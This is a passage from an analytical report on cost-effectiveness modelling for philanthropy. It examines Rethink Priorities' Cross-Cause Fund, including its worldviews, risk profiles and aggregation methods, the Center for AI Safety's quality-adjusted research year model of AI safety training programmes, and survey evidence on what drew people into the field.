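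Rethink Priorities acknowledged the model's limits. When people know almost nothing about an input, the ends of its range are somewhat arbitrary, and the extreme draws that dominate the mean come from those ends. The model also draws every input independently. If a civilisation that spreads quickly is also harder to wipe out, for example, high speeds and long survival will occur together more often than the model assumes, and the true mean will be higher. Other connections between inputs could make the mean much lower, or even negative. Running more draws cannot reveal that the model lacks an important input or combines the inputs wrongly. Rethink Priorities concluded that the model should influence people's beliefs but is inadequate for definitive comparisons.

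### How the Cross-Cause Fund scores its options

The Cross-Cause Fund has to settle this question for the money that donors put into it, and it uses a model to do so. At launch, the model covered eight funds. Two work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund), three on animal welfare (the EA Animal Welfare Fund and two run by the Navigation Fund) and three on catastrophic risks (Sentinel Bio for biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy's funds for nuclear weapons and AI). Anyone can run a version of the model through the Donor Compass, an online tool with a short quiz and an advanced mode.

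The first step is to estimate what each fund achieves. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which it updated during the year, researchers simulate the work a fund is likely to support thousands to millions of times. They keep the results in units that suit the work, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering prevented. They also divide the effects into six periods: 0–5 years, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500, and beyond 500.

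Some of these estimates involve a lot of guesswork, even when the results of the work can be counted. Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, explained one of them in a comment under Webster's announcement of the first distribution. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated that The Humane League's campaigns against cages helped 2 to 44 hens per dollar in 2025. The Humane League reported two hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024. Duffy multiplied the second figure by 6 to 15, to allow for campaigns that made companies change sooner, and cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably achieves less than past dollars did. She gave both sources equal weight and got about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. She called the 70% a rough guess and said the best figures available for the fund's first version measured average cost-effectiveness, although the fund needed marginal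 cost-effectiveness.

The second step is to define worldviews, which in the Cross-Cause Fund's model are bundles of moral weights, attitudes to risk and opinions about the future. Rethink Priorities gives each worldview a credence, meaning a probability that it is right. There were 14 worldviews at launch. Each includes a factor between 0 and 1 for each period, which reduces effects that may fade or that nobody can judge. It also includes the probability that each kind of animal matters morally at all, and a separate weight for how much the animal matters if it does. The distinction matters to a cautious donor, who may want to avoid the gamble of helping a chicken that has an even chance of feeling nothing, but would not face that gamble with a chicken that certainly suffers half as much as a human.

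Rethink Priorities has also changed how it accounts for AI. At launch it cut the scores of every fund that does not work on AI by 40%, because AI might kill everyone or make the funds' work pointless. Its chief executive, Marcus Davis, chose this number by informally asking several people and adding his own judgement. By November the methodology gave each fund its own multiplier, which can be above 1 for work that AI makes more effective, and treated extinction separately.

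The third step turns the estimates into scores. For each type of effect,

score = moral weight × sum over periods of (effect in the period × factor for the period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* illustrates this with GiveWell's fund, using data from March 2026 and a worldview that values only humans. In the model, the fund saves 11,706, 910, 325 and 65 years of life in the first four periods, and none after that. Multiplying these by their factors (1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70) and by the moral weight of 1 gives 11,706 + 864.5 + 276.25 + 45.5, or about 12,892. (Rethink Priorities prints 12,895, a harmless error.) Adding the effects on disability and income brings the fund's score to 20,024. The effects are per $1 million, so this is about 20 years of healthy life per $1,000, close to the 19 that Rethink Priorities credited to malaria nets in 2023.

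Under the same worldview, Sentinel Bio scores 1.12 × 10^31. Almost all of that comes from people living more than 500 years from now, even though the worldview counts them at only a tenth of full value. That weight would have to fall from 0.1 to about 2 × 10^-28 before Sentinel Bio's effects on the distant future counted for less than GiveWell's whole score. In practice, the weight a donor chooses for the last period hardly matters, as long as it isn't zero.

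Scores this large depend on assuming a time of perils. Duffy wrote in the discussion of the launch that Rethink Priorities largely assumes such a period, partly because this makes the calculation manageable and partly because many people who work on these risks believe in it. She called the model's lack of any other path a weakness. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, as in Thorstad's example, and reducing it by one basis point cost $1 billion, $1 million would buy about 400,000 years of life, before any discount for time. That is still 20 times GiveWell's score, but moral weights and doubts about the evidence could plausibly outweigh the difference.

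### Risk profiles

Each fund's simulations give a spread of possible results. A risk profile is a rule for turning that spread into one number. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the main risk profiles.

The neutral profile is ordinary expected value. It multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

The upside-sceptical profile discounts the best outcomes. Everything up to the 97.5th percentile counts in full. Between there and the 99.9th percentile, an outcome at percentile *p* has the weight

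e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (*p* − 97.5))

The weight is about 22% at the 98th percentile and 1% at the 99th. Outcomes above the 99.9th percentile get zero weight. The calculation then divides by the average weight, so that a guaranteed benefit keeps its full value.

The downside-critical profile multiplies every outcome below zero by five and leaves the rest unchanged. If a project's possible gain and loss are the same size, it needs more than a five-in-six chance of success to get a positive score.

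The table applies these rules to four invented projects that each save 10,000 lives in expectation.

| Project | Neutral | Upside-sceptical | Downside-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to save 10,000 lives | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10% chance of saving 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% chance of saving 1 million | 10,000 | 31 | 10,000 |
| 60% chance of saving 50,000, 40% chance of costing 50,000 | 10,000 | 9,100 | −70,000 |

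Other profiles combine the last two rules, or trim gains more heavily the larger they are.

A donor might discount extreme gains because they doubt the simulations that produce them, or because they prefer safer projects even if the simulations are right. The first reason is a judgement about evidence, like Karnofsky's adjustment, and the second is a preference. Rethink Priorities originally handled both through risk profiles, but the November methodology has separate "skeptical profiles" for the first. This is an improvement, but the upside-sceptical rule is still cruder than Karnofsky's. It uses the same percentiles for every fund, so it would give almost no weight to a 1% chance of a huge benefit, even if that probability were as well established as the odds in a lottery. Rethink Priorities says that the 97.5% threshold is a judgement call and that another threshold would have given different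 results.

Switching from the neutral profile to the upside-sceptical one lowers the score of GiveWell's fund only slightly, from 20,024 to 19,796, but makes the scores of all three catastrophic-risk funds negative, because the model includes some chance that their work does harm. Under this worldview, a $10 million budget goes entirely to biosecurity with the neutral profile and entirely to GiveWell's fund with the upside-sceptical one.

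### Dividing the money

The model assumes a budget of $200 million and allocates it $2 million at a time, each time to the fund with the highest score. That fund's score then falls because the fund has already paid for its best opportunities, so the next $2 million may go to a different fund.

These diminishing returns spread money within a cause much more than between causes. In the published walkthrough, which uses $10 million increments, a neutral donor with $100 million gives $60 million to Sentinel Bio and $40 million to Longview's nuclear fund. The nuclear fund starts with a score of 1.11 × 10^31, 1% lower than Sentinel Bio's, so it moves ahead once Sentinel Bio's score falls slightly. GiveWell's fund would get nothing until the marginal value of both had fallen by a factor of more than 10^26, or until neither could use more money.

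The spread across causes therefore comes mainly from combining worldviews, which can be done in several ways. The simplest is credence weighting, which divides the money in proportion to the donor's credence in each worldview and allocates each share according to that worldview. A donor with $10 million who has 80% credence in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the neutral one would give $8 million to GiveWell's fund and $2 million to Sentinel Bio.

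Another method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to average each fund's scores across the worldviews, weighted by credence, and give the money to the fund with the highest average. GiveWell's average is about 19,800. Sentinel Bio's is 0.2 × 1.12 × 10^31 minus 0.8 × 5.18 × 10^29, or about 1.8 × 10^30. So Sentinel Bio gets all $10 million, although the donor thinks the other worldview is four times as likely to be right. On these scores, biosecurity would still get everything if the donor's credence in the neutral worldview were 5%, but GiveWell's fund would get everything if it were 4%.

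Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey of such procedures, also includes "My Favorite Theory", under which people act on the theory they find most credible. This donor would give everything to GiveWell's fund under that method. The three methods recommend giving 20%, 100% and none of the money to biosecurity, although the donor's beliefs about the world and morality are the same each time. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* treats such disagreement as a reason not to be confident that any one cause is best.

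The Cross-Cause Fund deals with the problem by running six aggregation methods (nine at launch) and averaging again, with each method's allocation weighted by the credence given to that method. If a donor split their credence equally between two of the methods, credence weighting and expected choiceworthiness, Sentinel Bio would get 60% of the $10 million and GiveWell's fund 40%. Rethink Priorities advises against giving any single method more than half the credence.

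It favours bargaining methods, which treat the worldviews like delegates who have to agree on a budget. The best-known is Nash bargaining, which in its basic form chooses the allocation with the highest product of the worldviews' gains, each measured from what that worldview would get without an agreement. Multiplying all of one worldview's scores by 10^27 multiplies every product by the same number, so the chosen allocation doesn't change and a worldview gains no influence from having enormous scores. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness would object that this throws away information, because a donor who gives real credence to a worldview should care if it implies that vastly more is at stake.

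Credence weighting has a different drawback, as the result can be little more than a copy of the inputs. In the last example of the walkthrough, a donor gives 45% credence to a worldview focused on the far future, 40% to one focused on animals, and 15% to one that favours GiveWell. The resulting portfolio is 45% catastrophic risks, 40% animal welfare and 15% global health. The work on cost-effectiveness affects only the choice of funds within each share.

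### The recommended split

Rethink Priorities posts its split on the fund's homepage and revises it as the model changes. At launch, 46% went to animal welfare, including 13% for the EA Animal Welfare Fund, according to comments under the announcement. In August, another commenter objected that animal welfare was getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and "AI risk" twice as much as public health. If "AI risk" meant all the catastrophic risks, those ratios imply a split of about 45% for animals, 36% for catastrophic risks and 18% for global health. Rethink Priorities says on the homepage that it is less confident in the split among the catastrophic-risk funds than in the others, because it depends on how much of the total risk comes from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons.

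It explains that animals get such a large share because there are very many of them, some projects help them cheaply, and the effects are easier to observe than a reduction in catastrophic risk. The share is limited because animals may matter far less than people and global health funds can absorb more money before their returns fall.

Webster reports that the first distribution, of more than $700,000, followed the recommended split. The model calculates that split for $200 million, nearly 300 times as much. Rethink Priorities treats each gift as part of the spending of a "megadonor", which makes sense if the fund grows to roughly that size. If it stays small, its grants will hardly affect any recipient's marginal returns, so donors will have less reason to spread their money among several funds in the same cause.

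### False precision

The main argument for explicit modelling is that anyone who splits money between malaria nets, hen welfare and pandemic prevention is already making assumptions about moral weights and risk, and nobody can hold all of them in mind and apply them consistently. Writing the assumptions down also lets other people find specific mistakes, which is harder to do with a grantmaker's unexplained hunch. Vasco Grilo asked how Duffy had reached the published range for cage-free campaigns, then 3.6 to 22 hens per dollar, and when she checked it she found that the upper end should have been 29. He also asked whether she should have discounted Animal Charity Evaluators' figure for diminishing returns, as she had the other estimate.

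In its *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities accepts that a single recommended split can look more certain than it is, and that many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. It publishes only one because a fund cannot use a range to decide where to send each dollar. This answers objections to the exact percentages well. A more serious worry is that equally reasonable inputs might give a completely different split, as they do in the walkthrough.

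The usual way to check this is a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs and records how much the results change. Duffy said in May that one would be out soon, and in November Rethink Priorities was still working on it. Without it, donors can't tell whether an animal welfare share of 46% could as easily have been 20% or 70%. Staff have released a few results. Davis wrote that raising the original AI discount from 40% to 90% gave little more to AI work and probably reduced the total for catastrophic risks, since the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear weapons. This makes the weak basis for the 40% figure less worrying, but it covers only one input. Most inputs are still single numbers, whereas users of the 2023 model could enter ranges.

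Adding detail to a model does not necessarily improve it. Puy and Saltelli (2022) warn in *Mind the hubris in mathematical modeling* that pursuing ever more detailed models creates practical dangers. Using a separate AI multiplier for each fund is more realistic than applying one discount to all of them, but it requires guessing eight numbers instead of one.

Rethink Priorities also argues that modelling easily pays for itself, because when donors are allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, an improvement of even 0.001% could justify spending a million dollars on a model. That figure is wrong. On $200 million, a 0.001% improvement is worth $2,000. Justifying the million dollars would take a 0.5% improvement, which should still be quite easy to achieve if causes differ in cost-effectiveness as much as Rethink Priorities believes. But donors would have to allocate the money according to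 the model, and the first distribution was smaller than the model's cost in this example.

Some critics say people don't have to choose between a model and a hunch. In a discussion of *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs*, one commenter argued that people can suspend judgement about the total consequences of their actions and decide for other reasons. The Cross-Cause Fund partly allows for this. At launch, five of its worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. But Rethink Priorities had to choose that 30%, and donors who suspend judgement still have to decide where to give.

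### Researcher bias

Researchers who dislike a model's result can look for reasons to change its inputs. Rethink Priorities argues that modellers can't fudge the numbers to get the result they want, because they have to accept whatever the formulas produce, but this is true only once someone has chosen the inputs.

Nick Laing raised a related concern when Rethink Priorities launched the fund. He had asked the chatbot Claude to classify the research team's past work. He wrote that half the team had been strong advocates of animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought the work was of very high quality, but that a model with perhaps hundreds of subjective choices could be biased towards its makers' opinions without anyone intending it.

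Davis replied that he didn't consider any organisation in effective altruism unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this was why his organisation published its assumptions. He also disputed that the people Laing listed were the main contributors, and said that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out as a global health researcher. People from each cause had told him that the team was too friendly to the others. He said that critics who thought a moral weight was too high should point to it. He added that most of the inputs are hard to use to tilt the result, because their effect on it is hard to predict.

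That last argument is weak, because anyone who can run the model can see what an input does. Davis is right that a list of past jobs cannot show that any number is wrong, but checking hundreds of choices is a lot to ask of outsiders. Grilo did find a specific problem in the Donor Compass quiz. Its lowest option for animals, apart from ignoring them, gave a shrimp 0.1% of the weight of a human. If weight were proportional to neuron count, which Grilo thinks is reasonable, it would be about 0.0001%, a thousand times lower. Davis agreed that more low options could be valuable, but said the team had kept the quiz simple and that people with detailed opinions should use the advanced mode. The default choices therefore left out a view that favours global health, though this affected the quiz and not the fund's own split.

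Seven of the eight funds Rethink Priorities recommends also belong to organisations that have given it grants or paid it for research. It discloses this, and says that it plays no part in the funds' grant decisions and makes its own estimates of what they achieve. The ties cover all three causes, so they are more reason to worry about which funds the model includes than about the share it gives to animals. A second model by an independent group would be a better test of bias than anyone's professional background. Laing and Davis both said they would welcome one, but nobody else is building one.

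### Meta-level work

The model has no scores for field-building or prioritisation research. Rethink Priorities says that leaving a fund out doesn't mean it is less cost-effective, and it lists the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports such work, among those it hopes to assess. For now, a donor can't use the Cross-Cause Fund or the Donor Compass to find out whether training another AI safety researcher is better than paying for biosecurity or malaria nets. To compare them, the model would need to estimate how much useful work the extra researcher would do and how much of it would have happened without the training.

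## Models of programmes that train and recruit people

The usual argument for field-building is that it multiplies a person's impact. If a researcher persuades an equally able friend to spend a career on the same problem, the researcher's lifetime contribution almost doubles. Asya Bergal (2026) defends this argument in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. She works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

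A researcher with 40 working years left might spend one of them trying to recruit a friend. If successful, the friend would do 40 years of research, so the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-forty chance of success.

That is a low bar, but the argument needs several premises. Bergal mentions two: recruiters must be able to persuade people as talented as themselves, and their own research must not be so good that even a short break would lose too much. The friend must also stay in the field, and must not take a job that somebody equally good would have filled. If the friend already had an even chance of joining, success adds only 20 years on average. If instead useful research will end in ten years and the friend needs two years of training, success adds just eight years, so the attempt needs at least a one-in-eight chance of succeeding.

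Bergal's evidence is mostly about persuasion and includes surveys in which people credited such programmes with influencing their careers. She says she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work. Her intuition is that many recent hires at safety organisations could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good that way. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that MATS looked at least competitive with his own organisation as a way to get more safety research done.

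### The quality-adjusted research year

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a model it had commissioned, which is the most explicit attempt to replace such intuitions with numbers. The model covers three events for professionals and four programmes for students. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the student programmes. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a year of research weighted by seven factors.

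| Factor | Equals 1 for | Other values in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year | Less for part-time research |
| Scientist-equivalence | A research scientist | 10 for a professor, 0.1 for an engineer or PhD student |
| Ability | The average machine-learning researcher | 0.9 to 1.5 for students |
| Relevance | Work on adversarial robustness | 0 for irrelevant work, 10 for work on trojans |
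| Productivity | The peak of a career | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Time discount | Research done now | 0.8 for research done in a year's time |
| Probability of staying in AI | Someone certain to stay | Falls over a career |

Adversarial robustness means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Trojans are harmful behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

Scientist-equivalence and ability stay constant in the formula, and the other five factors change over time. With *t* as the number of years since the programme began,

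QARYs per participant = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × probability of staying) d*t*

The programme's benefit is the difference between this total with the programme and without it, added up over all participants.

The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years and could then do research until year 60. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. The programme leads those who become scientists to work on adversarial robustness, when they would otherwise do irrelevant research. Every other factor is 1. Each student therefore produces 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs in expectation, and the ten produce 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

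### What short timelines do to the example

Many people in AI safety expect AI to overtake human researchers, or to cause a catastrophe, long before today's students retire. If useful research ends ten years from now, each student has eight useful years instead of 58. The ten students then produce 1.6 QARYs, or 8 per million dollars.

With these numbers, each useful year is worth exactly one QARY per million dollars, so the example is easy to vary. The next table shows the result for people who need different amounts of time before they can contribute.

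| Useful research ends in | Starts after 1 year | Starts after 2 years | Starts after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 59 | 58 | 53 |
| 10 years | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 years | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 years | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Short timelines also reduce what an existing researcher can achieve, so a funder choosing between field-building and direct work should compare the two over the same period. With ten years left, someone who starts after a year can do 90% as much work as someone already in the field, and someone who starts after seven years can do 30%. With three years left, those shares fall to 67% and zero.

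Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) makes the same point about outreach to school and college students, arguing that it is much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* went further, expecting that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved, so short timelines are mainly a reason against programmes for schools. The table supports her if a year is typical, but she was describing many cases she had seen, and a programme's average participant may take much longer.

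### From the example to real programmes

The Center for AI Safety added the factors in stages. The table gives QARYs per million dollars after each one.

| Programme | Cost | Cost and numbers only | Plus career prospects | Plus ability and relevance | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
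| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | 29,000 |

Atlas was a ten-day programme for school students that included a scholarship, and MLSS was a summer course for undergraduates. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a prize competition, and NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference. The first column of results uses the example's 1.16 QARYs for every student and 0.6 for every professional, so it mostly reflects cost per person. The figures imply that Atlas spent about $80,000 per student and the stipend scheme about $2,000.

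Accounting for career prospects raises the estimated value of the stipends most, because the modellers thought the stipends would make students much more likely to become researchers. It slightly lowers the estimate for the student group because some members are PhD students, who each count as a tenth of a scientist until they graduate. It cuts the estimate for the prize by more than half because many entrants were engineers.

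Adjusting for relevance then raises every result by a factor of between four and nine. The last stage cuts them again, mostly through the time discount. Atlas falls by a factor of about 70, MLSS and the stipends by about 50, the student group by 20 and the professional events by 14. The cuts are larger for programmes whose participants will take longer to start doing research. The stipends are three times as cost-effective as the prize before this stage, but slightly less cost-effective than the prize after it.

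The inputs came from people who had run such programmes and from Center for AI Safety staff, who then adjusted them for consistency. The modellers called them first-pass guesses. Atlas's organisers were too busy to give input. Where the modellers were very unsure about Atlas, they leaned towards optimism, which makes its low score more convincing.

The modellers describe the results as surprisingly stable, but they mostly tested small changes, such as raising and lowering students' job prospects by a third and fixed costs by a factor of about three. The relevance of the research is far less certain. They acknowledge that two plausible views about which research matters could change a programme's benefit by a factor of 1,000. They also estimated the benefit of a version of the prize with slightly less money and a topic they rated ten times as relevant, preventing AI systems from seeking power,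 at 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the original. A funder who disagrees with the Center for AI Safety about which topics matter should therefore expect to disagree with its ranking too.

### The $5,200 social

The model credits one conference social with 150 QARYs, almost twice what it gives for paying an outstanding scientist for a year. A reader who examined the code found that the social raised the average relevance of an attendee's research from 0.206 to 0.257. About 300 people attended, and each counted on average as 2.2 scientists because many were professors. After all the discounts, the rest of a career was worth about 4.4 years. Multiplying these gives

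300 × 2.2 × 0.051 × 4.4 ≈ 148 QARYs

A rise of 0.05 would result if one attendee in 200 permanently switched from irrelevant work to research as relevant as work on trojans. The model therefore assumes that the party led the equivalent of one and a half people to make this switch. That seems high, since the organisers counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee, and nobody checked what attendees worked on before or afterwards.

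The social could still have been a very good use of $5,200. In this model, converting one average attendee is worth about 97 QARYs. To match the scientist's 170 QARYs per million dollars, the social needed to produce only 0.9 QARYs, so a 1% chance of converting one person would have been enough. The precise figure of 29,000 isn't credible, but it isn't needed to conclude that a cheap event can be as cost-effective as a salary.

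No funder could spend $1 million at that rate, however, because it would take about 190 such socials and NeurIPS happens once a year. The modellers noted that socials scale much less well than prizes and workshops. Even for the workshop, their figures show that the last dollars spent achieved much less than the average. With $75,000 less in prize money, it would have produced 250 QARYs instead of 360, so the last $75,000 added 110. That is about 1,500 per million dollars, less than half the average of 3,300.

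### The 20% discount

The modellers value research 20% less for every year it is delayed, because someone who joins a field of three people can influence its direction far more than someone who joins a field of 300. They think 30% is also plausible, and that short timelines would be another reason for a high discount rate.

The growth of the field since then fits this reasoning. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from a career-advice charity, says that the number of people working full-time on reducing AI risks grew by 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen to over a thousand, or about 54% a year. If a researcher's value is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field, it falls by about 35% a year at that rate of growth.

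But some people argue that the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, and so should come later. This disagreement greatly affects the estimated value of students who will finish a PhD in eight years. At a 20% annual discount, six research years at that point equal one today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable every year would need only 0.23, and so would value the same student about 26 times as highly.

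The 20% discount lowers the estimate in the simple example from 58 QARYs per million dollars to 2.9. Assuming that useful research also ends after ten years lowers it only to 2.4, because the discount has already removed most of the value of later work. A funder who accepts the discount therefore has much less reason to revise the model when timelines shorten, at least for people who can start within two years.

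### The researchers in the comparison

The modellers compared the programmes with paying researchers directly. Funding a scientist to study trojans for one year costs $500,000 and produces 84 QARYs, or 170 per million dollars. Funding a PhD student for five years costs $250,000 and produces 8.7 QARYs, or 35 per million dollars. On these figures, the student group is slightly less cost-effective than the scientist, and the stipends are twice as cost-effective.

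One year of work can count as 84 because the model assumes that the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which discounts for time and productivity reduce to 84. The comparison assumes that the scientist would otherwise have done irrelevant work, so it overstates the benefit of paying someone already in AI safety.

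The assumption about ability favours direct funding. If both had average ability, the scientist would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars and the PhD student 3.5. MLSS would then be about as cost-effective as the scientist, the student group would be eight times as cost-effective, and even Atlas would do better than the PhD student. Some difference in ability is reasonable, because a funder can choose a scientist with a proven record but can't choose undergraduates that way. However, the modellers give no evidence that the difference should be tenfold.

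One reader could not find the tenfold figure for ability in the published files, where every ability setting was one, as was the average that the code printed. He asked where the ten came from but got no reply. An ability of one and a relevance of ten would give the scientist about 8.4 QARYs instead of 84, so another factor of ten must enter the calculation. This is probably a documentation problem, but an outsider can't confirm that from the settings alone.

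### Work the model leaves out

The QARY counts only research, so the model gives no value to politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. A student who becomes a senior adviser on AI policy counts the same as one who leaves the field. The model also subtracts nothing for trainees who speed up AI development.

These omissions may matter more than any of the inputs. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand AI and what is at stake, and very little from research. If so, the model could rank programmes badly even with perfect data, because a student group that sends half its members into government would look worse than one that sends them all into laboratories. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimated that programmes would train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and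 only about 300 other fellows. That makes it harder to justify giving the other fellows no weight.

The modellers suggested setting a fixed exchange rate between QARYs and other kinds of work. This would make a funder's priorities consistent, but the rate would be another guess.

### The cost of one more researcher

Later estimates are simpler and mostly measure the cost of adding one person to the field. For Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin followed 101 participants from three online camps run by the programme, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. Of these, 21 had published on AI after the camp but not before. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in the area and had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin concluded that the camp brings 5% to 10% of participants into the field.

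A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000. That works out at $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, and Arb considered $12,000 to $30,000 most likely. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Both are reasons for caution, although Arb disclosed them and included unflattering figures in the report.

Holton tried converting the result into QARYs. If each new researcher costs $30,000 and does ten quality-adjusted years of work, $1 million buys 333 QARYs. Another commenter pointed out that with a 20% discount even an endless career is worth only about five years. Holton then used 4.5 years and assumed that half the recruits became scientists, which gave about 75 QARYs. He added that a three-year delay before they started would halve this again. All these figures are for research no more relevant than adversarial robustness. If the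 recruits worked on a topic as relevant as trojans, the 75 would become 750, so the figure of 75 is not directly comparable with the 2023 results.

A recruit also needs a salary. Arb Research estimated that funding an existing researcher costs about $80,000 a year, so ten years of work costs $800,000 on top of the $30,000 it took to find the person. If a university or government pays the salary, the original funder gets the research for $30,000. If the original funder pays it, recruitment is under 4% of the total, and the value of the spending depends mainly on whether another researcher is worth $80,000 a year.

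MATS objected that its main purpose is to accelerate people already heading into the field, not to convert new ones. Measured in QARYs with a 20% annual discount, a whole career is worth 4.5 discounted years, and starting it one year earlier adds about 0.9. Accelerating five people by a year is therefore worth as much as converting one. Without a discount, it would take 40 people, assuming 40-year careers.

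The difference matters for BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses on AI safety. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 342 offers of places at about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *2022 AI alignment course*, reports that 105 more participants were working on AI safety afterwards. The course probably caused 20 of these moves and accelerated the other 85. Counting only the 20, each new person cost about £7,500. If the course also brought the other 85 into the field a year sooner, that was worth another 17 new people, and the cost per person falls to about £4,100.

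80,000 Hours applies the multiplier argument to BlueDot's whole history. The courses have reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If a course made each of these people 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot has added almost 100 careers with a staff of seven. The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so at 1% BlueDot would have added about ten careers.

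Costs this low cannot continue indefinitely. BlueDot has since raised $35 million, which at £7,500 (roughly $10,000) per person would add 3,500 people, about three times as many as the whole field employed in 2025. As the courses grow, they will have to reach people who are less interested or harder to place.

Few programmes publish enough to update these estimates. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) and found only one that gave a full cost per outcome. She also argues that a placement enlarges the field only if the job would not have gone to someone equally good, so estimates should account for this as well as subtracting the people who would have entered the field anyway. In the earlier example, a fellowship spent $1 million and added five researchers, at $200,000 each. If two of the five took jobs that equally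 good applicants would have filled, it added only three, at about $333,000 each.

Neither the QARY model nor the cost per new researcher includes this second correction, which is probably largest for programmes that train junior researchers. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek which suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers, while 2,000 to 2,500 fellows graduate from research programmes in 2026. 80,000 Hours replies in effect that the best applicant is often much better than the second-best, and that some senior posts stay empty because nobody suitable can be found. A programme that produces people who can fill those posts adds nearly all of their work. If new donors pay for more posts, junior recruits will also displace fewer people. Employers know how good their second choice was, but Thomas-Walters found almost nobody who had asked them.

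## Surveys and follow-ups of people the programmes reached

The QARY model relied on guesses about how much each programme changed people's careers. Coefficient Giving has asked the people themselves in two large surveys, and some programmes have traced their former participants years later.

### Coefficient Giving's two surveys

In 2020 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, asked advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to recommend people whose careers had come to look unusually valuable since mid-2017. It chose that cutoff so that its survey would cover fairly recent influences. It invited 242 people and offered each $200. Of these, 217 replied, although the questionnaire took most of them two or three hours.

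Respondents first listed anything since their teens that had increased the good they expected to do, and chose the four most important items. They then saw a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Staff gave 10 points for "helped me a lot", 3 for "helped" and 1 for "slightly helped", with matching negative scores for hindrance. They also weighted each person by a guess at how much good that person's career would do.

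Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, summarises the results in *Introduction & Takeaways*. Organisations got 60% to 70% of the credit that respondents gave to the 34 items, written works got 20% to 30%, and groups got 10% to 20%. The highest-scoring items got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, whereas Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts had done over 100 times as much as the rest. These are total points, not points per dollar, so they are compatible with the much wider spread in the QARY model.

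Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40% to 55% of the credit for all groups, including those outside universities. Rose suggests that groups at places like Princeton and MIT might have room to achieve more. That may be right, or the four successful groups may have had unusually many members who would have done this work anyway.

Coefficient Giving ran a similar survey in 2023. Bergal reports that 329 people answered, including staff of AI companies, people at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. They listed the four most important influences on their career path without prompting. About 60% named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding.

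| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's online course | 5 | 2% |

### What a sample of successes can show

Everyone in these surveys was already doing the work or seemed likely to do it. Their answers are good evidence about how people enter the field, and can also show that a programme had little influence. If a programme ran for years and almost nobody in a small, well-surveyed field mentions it, it probably didn't bring many people in.

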